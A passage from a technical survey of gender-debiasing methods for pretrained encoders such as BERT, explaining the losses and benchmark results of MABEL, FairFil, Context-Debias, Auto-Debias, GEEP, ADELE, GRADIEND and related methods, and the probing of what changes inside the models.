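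A loss that only rewarded similarity would have a trivial solution, since an encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would get a perfect score. Contrastive learning avoids this by also using sentences that do not belong together. Suppose a batch contains "A surgeon is washing her hands", the matching sentence "Someone is washing" and the unrelated "A dog is asleep". If the surgeon sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its match and 0.7 with the dog sentence, the probability of picking the match is

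*e*^(0.8/τ) / [*e*^(0.8/τ) + *e*^(0.7/τ)],

where the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. With τ = 0.1 the probability is 0.73, and the loss, its negative logarithm, is 0.31. If training lowers the similarity with the dog sentence to 0.3, the probability rises to 0.993 and the loss drops to 0.007.

### MABEL's three losses

He and colleagues built their method, MABEL, on entailment pairs, in which the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). They took the pairs from SNLI, whose short sentences come from image captions, and MNLI, which covers more genres. Keeping only pairs with a gendered word left 112,700 from SNLI and 21,500 from MNLI, about 134,000 in total. (The paper's overview calls these sentences, but the figures count pairs.)

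They then added a gender-swapped copy of every pair, using a list of ten word pairs and their plurals. The list has "his" and "her" but not "him" or "wife", so "His wife thanked him" becomes "Her wife thanked him".

Write *p* and *h* for the vectors of a premise and its hypothesis, *p*′ and *h*′ for those of the swapped copies, and *s* for cosine similarity. The contrastive loss for pair *i* is

*L*CL = −log [*e*^(*s*(*pᵢ*, *hᵢ*)/τ) / *Zᵢ*] − log [*e*^(*s*(*p*′*ᵢ*, *h*′*ᵢ*)/τ) / *Z*′*ᵢ*],

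*Zᵢ* = Σⱼ [*e*^(*s*(*pᵢ*, *hⱼ*)/τ) + *e*^(*s*(*pᵢ*, *h*′*ⱼ*)/τ)],

where the sum covers all pairs in the batch, and *Z*′*ᵢ* is the same sum with *p*′*ᵢ* in place of *pᵢ*.

He and colleagues expected this loss to bring similar concepts of opposite gender closer together, but it can also push them apart. *Zᵢ* includes the swapped version of the correct hypothesis, so the loss is lower when "A woman in scrubs is washing her hands" is closer to "A woman is washing" than to "A man is washing". This matches the meaning of the sentences, but it trains the encoder to keep the genders apart. If the hypothesis has no gendered word, as in "Someone is washing", swapping produces an identical sentence, and He and colleagues leave the duplicate out of the sum. The loss then pulls the premise about the woman and the premise about the man towards the same vector.

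The alignment loss compares the original pair with its copy. For a batch of *m* pairs,

*L*AL = (1/*m*) Σ [*s*(*p*′*ᵢ*, *h*′*ᵢ*) − *s*(*pᵢ*, *hᵢ*)]².

If the similarity between premise and hypothesis is 0.80 in the version about a man and 0.60 in the version about a woman, the pair's loss is (0.80 − 0.60)² = 0.04. Training to reduce this loss pushes the two similarities closer together.

The alignment loss doesn't require the two versions of a sentence to be close to each other. For example, if *p*, *h*, *p*′ and *h*′ are vectors in a plane at 0°, 30°, 90° and 120°, the similarity between *p* and *h* and the similarity between *p*′ and *h*′ are both cos 30° ≈ 0.87, so the loss is zero. Yet *p* and *p*′ are at right angles, and a classifier could easily tell which sentence is about a woman.

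The third part is the ordinary masked-word loss. The total is

*L* = (1 − α) *L*CL + α *L*AL + λ *L*MLM, with α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1.

The contrastive loss has the largest weight, 0.95. If every pair in a batch had similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, the alignment loss would add only 0.002 to the total. Training makes two passes over the data and takes less than eight hours on one graphics processor.

### Results against three earlier methods

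He et al. compared MABEL with three other methods meant to debias an encoder for any task. Sent-Debias (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*) is a form of projection. It swaps gendered words in natural sentences, finds the main directions of variation among the resulting vectors, and subtracts them from every new sentence vector. Context-Debias (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021, *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*) retrains the encoder to make occupation words unrelated to gendered words. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) adds a small trained filter on top of an unchanged encoder.

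| Measure (ideal score) | BERT | Sent-Debias | Context-Debias | FairFil | MABEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, language modelling (100) | 84.17 | 84.20 | 85.42 | 44.85 | 84.80 |
| StereoSet, stereotype score (50) | 60.28 | 59.37 | 59.35 | 50.93 | 56.92 |
| StereoSet, ICAT (100) | 66.86 | 68.42 | 69.45 | 44.01 | 73.07 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50) | 57.25 | 52.29 | 58.01 | 49.03 | 50.76 |
| Bias in Bios, accuracy in % (100) | 84.14 | 83.56 | 83.67 | 83.18 | 84.85 |
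| Bias in Bios, overall gap in points (0) | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Bias in Bios, RMS gap (0) | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| Bias-NLI, net neutral (1) | 0.799 | 0.793 | 0.858 | 0.829 | 0.900 |
| Bias-NLI, fraction neutral (1) | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.883 | 0.977 |
| Bias-NLI, share above 0.7 (1) | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.845 | 0.935 |
| WinoBias, type 1 difference (0) | 32.79 | 30.98 | 26.14 | 32.43 | 23.73 |
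| WinoBias, type 2 difference (0) | 12.48 | 11.44 | 9.57 | 14.03 | 3.41 |

MABEL's clearest gains are on WinoBias. On type 1 sentences, the F1 difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases was nine points smaller for MABEL than for BERT, and the standard deviation over three runs was below two for both. Most of the reduction came from the anti-stereotypical sentences, where F1 rose from 54.0 to 61.2. On the stereotypical ones, it fell slightly, from 86.6 to 84.9. F1 on ordinary pronoun resolution stayed at 73.5, so the reduction in bias did not come from a general decline in task performance.

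On Bias in Bios, by contrast, the RMS gap fell only from 0.144 to 0.132, a drop about as large as the standard deviation between BERT's runs (0.01). The overall gap halved, but it was only 1.2 points before.

The improvement on CrowS-Pairs is about 17 of the 262 pairs, compared with three for the CDA encoder in He and colleagues' comparison. The StereoSet result is less independent, because they used StereoSet scores to choose the learning rate, the batch size and α. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the stereotype score was 59.71, barely better than BERT's.

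SEAT results appear only in an appendix, where MABEL's mean effect was 0.499 and BERT's was 0.354, so by that measure bias increased. General ability did not decline, as MABEL averaged 82.0 over eight GLUE tasks and BERT averaged 81.8. The averages for Sent-Debias and Context-Debias both fell to 79.4.

### Removing one loss at a time

To find out what each part contributes, He and colleagues trained versions of MABEL with one loss missing.

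| Version | StereoSet, language modelling | StereoSet, stereotype score | CrowS-Pairs | Bias-NLI, net neutral | Bias-NLI, fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 84.6 | 56.2 | 50.8 | 0.917 | 0.983 |
| No masked-word loss | 55.8 | 51.1 | 44.3 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| No contrastive loss | 84.9 | 57.2 | 54.6 | 0.858 | 0.884 |
| No alignment loss | 85.0 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 0.878 | 0.890 |

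Without the masked-word loss, the language modelling score fell from 84.6 to 55.8, close to chance, because the encoder's vectors had changed and the old prediction layer no longer worked with them. The near-ideal stereotype score of 51.1 probably reflects random choices. Bias-NLI results barely worsened, because fine-tuning replaces the prediction layer. Someone who needs the encoder only for classification could perhaps omit this loss, but StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs would then be useless for checking the encoder's bias.

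Removing either the contrastive or the alignment loss raised MABEL's stereotype score on StereoSet by only about one point, and both versions still scored about three points better than the original BERT. Much of MABEL's gain on StereoSet may therefore come from masked-word training on the swapped sentences, which is ordinary CDA. None of these versions used the masked-word loss alone, so the results don't confirm this. The two sentence-level losses made more difference on CrowS-Pairs (nine or ten pairs each) and on Bias-NLI.

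He and colleagues also tried training on different text. Training on only the 21,500 MNLI pairs gave a stereotype score of 55.7, slightly better than training on all 134,000 pairs. They suggest that MNLI's more varied vocabulary helped. The score stayed between 55.7 and 58.9 for every kind of text they tried, including paraphrases and single sentences from other sources. The main advantage of entailment pairs was that they better preserved language modelling. The language modelling score fell to between 77 and 79 with paraphrases or single sentences.

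### Does entailment data explain the Bias-NLI gain?

Bias-NLI tests judgements about entailment. Every model, including BERT, is fine-tuned on SNLI before the test, but MABEL also trains on entailment pairs earlier. This extra training might improve MABEL's score, regardless of what it has learned about gender.

In an appendix to the paper, He and colleagues controlled for this by testing a SimCSE encoder trained on unswapped SNLI pairs. SimCSE produces sentence vectors using a similar contrastive loss on entailment pairs, without swapping any words. The closest comparison is with the version of MABEL that used only SNLI.

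| Encoder | Net neutral | Fraction neutral |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.799 | 0.879 |
| SimCSE, unswapped SNLI pairs | 0.830 | 0.951 |
| MABEL, SNLI only | 0.885 | 0.973 |
| MABEL, SNLI and MNLI | 0.917 | 0.983 |

The unswapped pairs account for about three quarters of the gain that MABEL made with SNLI alone when measured by fraction neutral, and about a third when measured by net neutral. Practice with entailment therefore explains a good part of the improvement, but not all of it. He et al. conclude only that it doesn't explain all of the improvement.

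A further test with the encoder's weights frozen supports MABEL more strongly. When both methods included the masked-word loss, fraction neutral was 0.837 for MABEL and 0.551 for SimCSE. Without that loss, the scores were much closer, at 0.853 for MABEL and 0.792 for SimCSE.

The choice of sentence pairs also affects the score, even when the gender swap stays the same. Treating contradictory SNLI sentences as matches gave a net neutral score of 0.710, worse than the original BERT. Bias-NLI is evidently sensitive to what an encoder has learned about inference in general.

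Other entailment tests of bias have similar problems. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tested models for stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people using word probabilities and entailment judgements. Further training on news text lowered one large BERT model's word-probability score from 70.7 to 58.5, where 50 is ideal, but raised its entailment score from 63.2 to 79.5. They also tried eight ways of turning the entailment probabilities into a bias score. Only five of the 28 pairs of these scores had an *R*² above 0.5, so conclusions can depend on the choice of formula.

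### Pulling the two versions together

FairFil comes closer to the original idea of comparing a sentence with its swapped copy. Cheng and colleagues give the example "He is good at playing his basketball" and the same sentence with "she" and "her". The encoder stays frozen, and a one-layer network, the filter, turns its sentence vectors into new vectors *d* and *d*′. For a batch of *N* sentences, training maximises

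(1/*N*) Σᵢ log { *e*^*g*(*dᵢ*, *d*′*ᵢ*) / [(1/*N*) Σⱼ *e*^*g*(*dᵢ*, *d*′*ⱼ*)] },

where *g* is a second small network that scores how well two vectors match. This quantity estimates the mutual information between *d* and *d*′, that is, how much one reveals about the other.

However, two vectors can have high mutual information without being similar. The swap always turns a sentence about a woman into one about a man, and vice versa. If the filter keeps gender in the vectors, *g* can use it to rule out copies with the wrong gender and find the right one more easily. The objective can therefore reward the filter for keeping the gender information it is supposed to remove.

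Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this objective can leave bias behind. They add an optional second term, which minimises the estimated mutual information between *d* and the vectors of the gendered words in the sentence. On SEAT, their only test of bias, the mean effect fell from 0.354 to 0.179 without this term and to 0.150 with it.

He and colleagues rebuilt FairFil because its code was not public, and they left out the optional term. Their version had a similar SEAT score of 0.188, but its language modelling score fell sharply to 44.85 because the prediction layer had not been trained to use the filtered vectors. It performed slightly worse than BERT on WinoBias type 2 sentences.

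They also tried two more direct replacements for MABEL's alignment loss. One was a contrastive loss like FairFil's, but with cosine similarity as the score, so that the two versions of a sentence had to be close. The other was meant to maximise the two versions' cosine similarity without using unrelated sentences. With the encoder frozen, the RMS gap on Bias in Bios was 0.200 for BERT, 0.172 with MABEL's own loss, 0.180 with the contrastive loss and 0.234 with the similarity-only loss. Accuracy was also lower with the similarity-only loss, at 75.3% compared with 79.6% for BERT.

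One possible reason is that vectors forced to ignore "her" and "his" lose other useful information as well. But the printed formula for the last loss is

−[*s*(*p*, *p*′) − *s*(*h*, *h*′)],

averaged over pairs. Minimising it would pull the two premises together and push the two hypotheses apart. If the experiment used the formula as printed, its poor result is not a fair test of pulling both together.

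### Context-Debias and the right angle

Context-Debias works on words and needs no swapped copies. Kaneko and Bollegala took about 87,700 sentences from news commentary, each containing either a gendered word such as "she" or a target word such as "doctor" that ought to be neutral. For each gendered word *a* they computed an average vector *v*(*a*). Training then minimises

*L*orth = Σ [*v*(*a*) · *E*(*t*, *x*)]²,

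where *E*(*t*, *x*) is the vector of target word *t* in sentence *x*. The sum covers all gendered words, target words and sentences. It is zero when every target vector is at right angles to every average gendered vector. A second term, *L*reg, penalises any change to the vectors in sentences that contain gendered words, and the total is 0.2 *L*orth + 0.8 *L*reg.

Context-Debias pushes the dot products of the vector for "doctor" with the vectors for "he" and "she" to zero. This is stricter than neutrality, which only requires the two products to be equal. The three words also share some meaning, for instance that they refer to people, and the loss may weaken that connection too.

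The method lowered the SEAT effect for careers and family from 1.04 to 0.68 in BERT when applied to every layer. In RoBERTa, it cut all three SEAT effects by more than half, but average accuracy on five language tasks fell from 80.6 to 68.7. ALBERT's accuracy fell almost as much, from 79.2 to 67.5. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two encoders are more sensitive to further training.

A control supports that explanation. Kaneko and Bollegala repeated the training with words assigned at random to the gendered and target groups, and the averages still fell, to 66.5 for RoBERTa and 66.7 for ALBERT, so the damage does not depend on removing gender in particular.

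The same control also weakens one of the method's main results. On the paper's version of the Bias-NLI test, BERT's net neutral score rose from 82.3% to 87.8% with the proper word groups. Random groups produced nearly two thirds of that gain, raising the score to 85.8% without deliberately separating occupations from gender.

### Auto-Debias and prompts that expose disagreement

*Auto-Debias* (Guo, Yang and Abbasi, 2022) compares the encoder's word predictions for the two genders instead of its vectors. The method uses no corpus. It first searches for short prompts that make the predictions after "he" and "she" as different as possible, then trains the encoder to make those predictions match.

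They measure disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*),

where the sums run over a list of stereotyped words. Suppose the list contains only "manager" and "receptionist", with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 after "he" and the reverse after "she". The average is 0.5 for each word, and the divergence is about 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

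The search starts with the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. It puts each one between a gendered word and a blank, keeps the 100 with the highest divergence, and extends these by another word. After five rounds it has 500 prompts of one to five words. The prompts are not normal English. One is "professional domestic central victoria". Guo and colleagues point out that the prompts contain words connected with stereotypes, such as "professional" and "political". The encoder is then trained on the prompts for one pass to minimise the same divergence.

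BERT's mean SEAT effect fell from 0.35 to 0.14, and its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.63 to 54.92. ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 56.87 to 47.86, passing the ideal of 50. RoBERTa's score on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 0.52 to 0.46, which Guo and colleagues connect with the changes to word probabilities. They also found that more training, prompts or target words could bring the SEAT effect very close to zero, but that this worsened language modelling.

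The loss is also limited to the words on the list. Two distributions can match on "manager" and "receptionist" and still differ on words outside the list. The automatic search finds new contexts, but people still have to supply the stereotypes.

### Pairs written by a larger model

A more recent method, Fair-Gender, uses pairs written by GPT-3.5. In *Bridging the Fairness Gap*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot for sentences that contain a gendered word and a neutral one, such as "she" and "boss", and then asked it to replace the gendered word and correct the pronouns. They removed the most toxic sentences and any that, based on a comparison of similar sentences, seemed unlikely to help the smaller encoder.

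The training loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to make the two versions of a sentence equally distant from sentences about the neutral words. Like the alignment loss in MABEL, it requires the two versions to relate to other sentences in the same way, but not to have the same vector. A second term keeps the encoder's vectors close to their original values. Gains levelled off after about 90,000 sentences.

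For BERT, Fair-Gender had a stereotype score of 55.34 and a language modelling score of 85.30, compared with 56.92 and 84.80 for MABEL. The two differ by about one sentence pair on CrowS-Pairs. The paper reports an ICAT score of 74.91 for Fair-Gender, but the stereotype and language modelling scores it reports give 76.2.

Yu and colleagues also tested Auto-Debias on StereoSet, a benchmark that the original Auto-Debias paper did not include. The stereotype score was 52.88, close to the ideal of 50, but the language modelling score fell from 84.17 to 74.08.

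The RoBERTa results are difficult to interpret. Yu and colleagues report a stereotype score of 53.65 and a language modelling score of 71.75 for the original encoder, whereas Meade and colleagues measured 66.32 and 88.93. Fair-Gender lowered the first stereotype score only slightly, to 53.54. Yu and colleagues report results after fine-tuning only for BERT and ALBERT, on three general language tasks that do not measure gender bias. These results therefore give no evidence that a system built on Fair-Gender would treat women and men more equally.

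## Updating only part of the encoder

Most of the methods so far update every weight in the encoder. This takes time and memory, and it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites what it learned before as it learns something new. For example, an encoder trained further on sentences about surgeons and nurses could get worse at tasks unrelated to gender.

### How much an encoder can forget

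Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) measured this damage in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention a profession, added a gender-swapped copy of each, and trained all of RoBERTa's weights on them for 100,000 steps. The text came to 6.1 GB, compared with 160 GB in RoBERTa's pretraining.

The average score after fine-tuning on eight GLUE tasks was 80.2, down from 86.5 for the original encoder. The losses were largest on tasks with little training data. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 64.1 to 38.9, while on MNLI, a large inference dataset, it fell only from 87.7 to 87.2.

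Swapping the words caused little of this drop. When Fatemi and colleagues trained on the same sentences without swapping, the average still fell to 81.4, so about five of the six lost points came from long training on a narrow corpus. The choice of sentences therefore mattered more here than the artificiality of swapped text, which Parihar and colleagues blame.

Forgetting also depends on the encoder and the length of training. BERT lost only 0.7 points in a 10,000-step run, and RoBERTa lost 0.3 in Meade and colleagues' 2,000-step run.

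### GEEP and new vectors for professions

Fatemi and colleagues' remedy, GEEP (gender equality prompt), freezes the whole encoder. It gives each of 303 profession words a new, randomly initialized input vector and trains only these vectors on the balanced text. When the encoder processes "The surgeon washed her hands", it uses the new vector for "surgeon", but all its original weights are unchanged. Each vector has 768 numbers, so GEEP trains 303 × 768 = 232,704 weights, about 0.2% of the encoder.

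The table compares GEEP with training all the weights. The original RoBERTa scores 50.9 on Winogender and 86.5 on GLUE.

| Training steps | Winogender accuracy, all weights | Winogender accuracy, GEEP | GLUE, all weights | GLUE, GEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 51.6 | 64.3 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| 50,000 | 54.6 | 64.5 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| 100,000 | 57.3 | 64.5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

GEEP made nearly all of its Winogender gain in the first 20,000 steps, while losing only 0.6 points on GLUE, so the remaining 80,000 steps did more harm than good. Freezing matters more than adding the new vectors. When Fatemi and colleagues added the vectors but trained all the parameters, Winogender accuracy was 58.6 and the GLUE average was 80.4.

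Winogender accuracy is an indirect measure of bias, though. The model chooses between two nouns, so the original score of 50.9 is close to guessing. A higher score shows better pronoun resolution, but not whether the model is equally accurate on sentences with "he" and "she". A more direct test on BERT measured the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", averaged over the 303 professions. The average was 0.44 originally, 0.16 after training all the weights and 0.13 with GEEP, so the two methods perform similarly on this measure.

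Fatemi and colleagues attribute GEEP's remaining losses to discarding the old profession vectors, but that doesn't easily explain why its CoLA score fell by 13.6 points. Few CoLA sentences are likely to mention a profession, and GEEP leaves the encoder's output unchanged for those that don't.

### ADELE and small layers inside a frozen BERT

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, put the new weights between the old ones. Their method, ADELE, has three steps:

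1. Insert a small network, called an adapter, into each of BERT's 12 layers, after the layer's feed-forward part (which processes each token's vector separately).
2. Freeze all of BERT's original weights.
3. Train the adapters by masked language modelling on two-sided CDA text.

Each adapter computes

Adapter(*h*, *r*) = *U* · *g*(*D* · *h*) + *r*,

where *r* is a token's vector as it leaves the feed-forward part and *h* is the same vector after normalisation. The matrix *D* compresses the 768 numbers in *h* to 48, *g* is a non-linear function, and *U* expands the result to 768 numbers again. Because the adapter adds its output to *r*, it can only correct the vector, not replace it. The width of 48, known as the bottleneck, limits how complex the correction can be. *D* and *U* have 768 × 48 = 36,864 weights each, so twelve adapters have 12 × 2 × 36,864 = 884,736, or 0.8% of BERT's 110 million.

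Lauscher and colleagues used a third of Wikipedia and a large book corpus, with 193 word pairs for the swaps, and made two training passes over the resulting 105 million sentences. They compared ADELE with two of Google's Zari encoders, which are based on the larger version of BERT.

| Measure (ideal score) | BERT | Zari, CDA | Zari, dropout | ADELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability bias score, mean (0) | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
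| DisCo, difference in predictions (0) | 0.515 | 0.699 | 0.935 | 0.312 |
| WEAT effect size (0) | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.98 |
| Gendered STS-B, mean difference in ratings (0) | 0.313 | 0.087 | 0.118 | 0.121 |
| Bias-NLI, fraction neutral (1) | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.127 |
| Bias-NLI, net neutral (1) | 0.082 | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.173 |
| MNLI accuracy in % (100) | 84.77 | 85.52 | 86.06 | 84.13 |

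The clearest gains are in word predictions. On Bartl and colleagues' sentences, naming the occupation multiplied the odds of a male word by about 3.8 in BERT and 1.5 with ADELE.

ADELE did badly on WEAT, which here compares science and art words. BERT's effect was not statistically significant, but ADELE's was, and in the opposite direction. The order of the training text may be one reason. Lauscher and colleagues showed the adapters all the original sentences before the swapped ones, so each pass ended on text with reversed gender proportions, as in one-sided CDA.

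The Bias-NLI scores are very low for every model. BERT answered "neutral" for 1% of the pairs here, but for 88% when He and colleagues fine-tuned it on SNLI instead of MNLI. Scores on this test are therefore comparable only within one experiment.

### ADELE in other languages

Lauscher and colleagues also trained the adapters inside multilingual BERT, using only English text. The log probability bias score fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German. Bartl and colleagues found that grammatical gender distorts this score in German, so the German drop could reflect weaker stereotypes or weaker encoding of grammatical gender.

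On translated versions of the WEAT test, with vectors averaged over all layers, the effect in Italian fell from a significant 1.02 to an insignificant −0.25. In Russian it fell only from 1.49 to 1.24 and remained significant. In Croatian it went from −0.57 to 0.72, neither of which was significant. Some of the debiasing seems to carry over to other languages, but not reliably enough to skip testing in each one.

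### Fine-tuning with the adapters in place

In the experiments above, fine-tuning updated all the weights, including the adapters. Lauscher and colleagues repeated this fine-tuning with 10,000 to 200,000 MNLI examples, running each size five times. After 10,000 examples, ADELE was still much less biased than BERT on Bias-NLI. By 25,000, most of this advantage had gone, though a slight one remained at larger sizes. They call this loss "fairness forgetting". Scores varied widely between runs for both models, which they suspect is a weakness of the test.

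Lauscher and colleagues then froze both BERT and the debiasing adapters and trained a second set of adapters on top for the inference task. The fraction neutral rose from 0.127 to 0.557, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 81.3%. They conclude that freezing preserves the debiasing, but they did not report results for BERT with task adapters and no debiasing adapters. Training so few weights on MNLI might by itself make a model answer "neutral" more often, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from ADELE.

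Keeping the debiasing in separate parts also lets an engineer switch it off or distribute it without the rest of the encoder. *MAFIA* (2024) trains one adapter for each type of bias and learns how to combine them. *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (2022) tested CDA-trained adapters on BERT and on GPT-2, a decoder. Each model had shown significant bias on one dimension, and the adapters made that bias statistically insignificant in every case except a GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. Engineers can apply the method with the Python package *FairLangProc* (2025).

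### Adapters, prefixes and prompts compared

*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (Xie and Lukasiewicz, 2023) compares adapters with two other ways to change the behavior of a frozen encoder. Prompt tuning puts a few trainable vectors in front of the sentence, and the encoder processes them like extra words. Prefix tuning adds such vectors to the attention step of every layer, so every token can attend to them.

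They trained each version of BERT for two passes over a fifth of a gender-swapped Wikipedia, with five random seeds. Their adapters had a bottleneck of 16, a third the size of ADELE's. Pseudo-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better.

| Method | Trained weights | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet, stereotype score | StereoSet, language modelling | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
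| Original BERT | none | 57.25 | 60.28 | 84.17 | 5.17 |
| All weights | 109,514,298 | 56.11 | 56.43 | 84.22 | 5.52 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 51.68 | 56.04 | 84.97 | 4.93 |
| Prefix tuning | 294,912 | 53.59 | 57.82 | 84.75 | 4.43 |
| Prompt tuning | 12,288 | 57.56 | 58.07 | 84.71 | 4.64 |

Adapters did as well as full training on StereoSet, where the gap of 0.4 was smaller than the variation between seeds. On CrowS-Pairs they did better by about 12 pairs out of 262, and their scores varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.5, versus 2.2 for full training). Prefix tuning did worse than adapters despite training a similar number of weights, so where the new weights are placed matters, as well as how many there are. Prompt tuning had no effect on CrowS-Pairs.

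Updating only part of the encoder saved a modest amount of time and memory. Full training took about six hours and 19 GB of memory, while the other methods took four to five hours and 12 to 17 GB. Much of the time and memory goes to running each sentence through the whole network, which every training step has to do even with frozen weights.

Freezing did not protect factual knowledge either. Xie and Lukasiewicz asked the models to complete factual statements and counted how often the right word was among their top ten predictions. On one dataset, the share fell from 28.7% to 21.4% with full training and to 22.0% with adapters. On another, it fell from 56.9% to 53.7% with full training and to 51.7% with adapters. Each figure comes from one run, but the results show a limit of freezing. The original weights stay the same, but the adapters change the vectors that pass through them, which changes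 the predictions.

On WinoBias, the F1 gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 0.5 points with adapters and 2.9 points with full training. According to the paper's description, however, those runs started from the original BERT, so they do not show whether debiasing survives fine-tuning.

### Ten to a hundred examples

Training can also use little text. In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) trained on 10, 50 or 100 passages. They chose the passages where BERT's confidence in male and female words differed most, then replaced the gendered words with neutral ones ("they") or with phrases that name both genders ("he or she"). The loss covers only the replacement words. They don't mention freezing any weights, and they trained for 30 passes at a learning rate of 10⁻³, twenty times Bartl and colleagues' starting rate.

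With 100 Wikipedia passages and the "he or she" phrases, BERT's stereotype score fell from 60.3 to 58.0, but its language modelling score also fell, from 84.2 to 78.7. The combined ICAT score fell slightly, from 66.9 to 66.0, when calculated with StereoSet's formula, which the paper's own ICAT figures don't follow. An appendix gives 59.4 and 83.4 for what appears to be the same setting, which suggests less damage to language modelling but also hardly any reduction in the stereotype score. The neutral words barely changed the stereotype score.

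Results were better when the training passages came from StereoSet, but StereoSet also supplied the test. Thakur and colleagues did not test any fine-tuned systems and say they make no claim about downstream bias. The method is attractive in practice because a person can check 100 rewritten passages by hand but could not check millions.

### GRADIEND and editing the weights directly

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) also starts from a hidden pronoun, as in "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". It calculates one gradient for "she" and one for "he", showing how to change each weight to make that pronoun more likely. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels what they share, such as the need for a pronoun, and leaves the part related to gender.

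A second network learns to predict this difference from the gradient for the correct pronoun, ∇. It first squeezes the gradient into a single number, then expands that number into a change for every weight:

*h* = tanh(*a* · ∇ + *b*), change(*h*) = *h* *v* + *c*,

where *a*, *v* and *c* are each as long as the list of the encoder's weights, apart from the prediction layer. In training, *h* ends up near +1 for female pronouns and near −1 for male ones. To edit the encoder, Drechsel and Herbold choose a value of *h* and a strength α and compute

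*W*′ = *W* + α · change(*h*).

They tried 240 combinations and kept the one that best balanced the probabilities of women's and men's names without harming other predictions.

Like intermediate training, this method learns from the contrast between "he" and "she" and produces an ordinary encoder that anyone can fine-tune. But it makes a single edit to the encoder, whose strength and direction can be changed afterwards, rather than training the encoder on balanced text. Learning the edit takes considerable compute because the second network has three times as many weights as the encoder.

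For the smaller BERT, the best setting was *h* = 0, which removes the term *h* *v* and leaves only the constant *c*. The stereotype score fell from 61.2 to 60.5, well within the margin of error. For the larger BERT, it fell from 61.2 to 55.6. In an average ranking on StereoSet and SEAT, where 1 is best, GRADIEND scored 0.46 and CDA 0.44, although CDA covered only five of the seven models.

Drechsel and Herbold also used the method to create bias on purpose. One edit of the smaller BERT raised the total probability of women's names in their test sentences from 41% to 95% and lowered that of men's names to 3%. The edited model's StereoSet stereotype score was 59.0, better than that of the version meant to be balanced. The change in probabilities is strong evidence that *h* captures gender, and the score is a reason to doubt that StereoSet measures gender bias reliably.

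They also tried the edit before and after fine-tuning on a pronoun task with 104 test items. Nearly all the encoders got either 66 (63.46%) or 38 (36.54%) right. These counts add up to 104, as they would if each model gave the same answer to every item, so this experiment gives little evidence about whether the edit lasts.

### How much to update

Full training is practical for a group that publishes an encoder for others, because the result has the same structure as the original and users need no extra software. Training the full encoder can also change associations anywhere in the network. It risks some forgetting, but short runs on varied text have kept this small, and comparing GLUE scores before and after training would reveal most of it.

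Adapters offer the best balance in the direct comparison on BERT, with less bias than full training on one benchmark and equal bias on the other. They make the most sense when the team that debiases the encoder also controls the fine-tuning and can keep the adapters frozen. If users update every weight as usual, ADELE's results suggest that much of the benefit disappears. Users could train task adapters instead, but that loses part of the appeal of debiasing once for everyone, and it lowered accuracy on MNLI by about three points.

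The smallest updates suit narrower aims. GEEP quickly reduces bias for a known list of professions, but it does not change the vectors for names, hobbies or unlisted jobs. Prompt tuning trains the fewest weights, but on BERT it was the least effective of the three methods that Xie and Lukasiewicz compared with full training.

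## What changes in the internal representations

An encoder can make balanced word predictions while its vectors still encode gender, and a fine-tuned system works from those vectors. Researchers therefore have to examine the vectors directly to find out how intermediate training changes them.

### Probes and their weaknesses

A probe is a small classifier trained on an encoder's vectors to predict a property of the text. To probe for gender, a researcher freezes the encoder, runs it on biographies of people whose gender is known, and trains the probe to predict gender from the resulting vectors. If the probe is accurate on new biographies, the vectors contain information about gender.

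*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with this method. A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison, because probes do surprisingly well even on vectors from a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its output still depends on its input, so its vectors carry information about words like "she". A large probe can also memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. Complex probes often did almost as well on these labels as on real ones.

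### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to read a property as well as how accurately a probe can do it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without using the vectors, *n* labels of *K* kinds take

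*L*uniform = *n* log₂ *K*

bits, or one bit per label for two genders. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, a label takes only −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.15 bits for *p* = 0.9.

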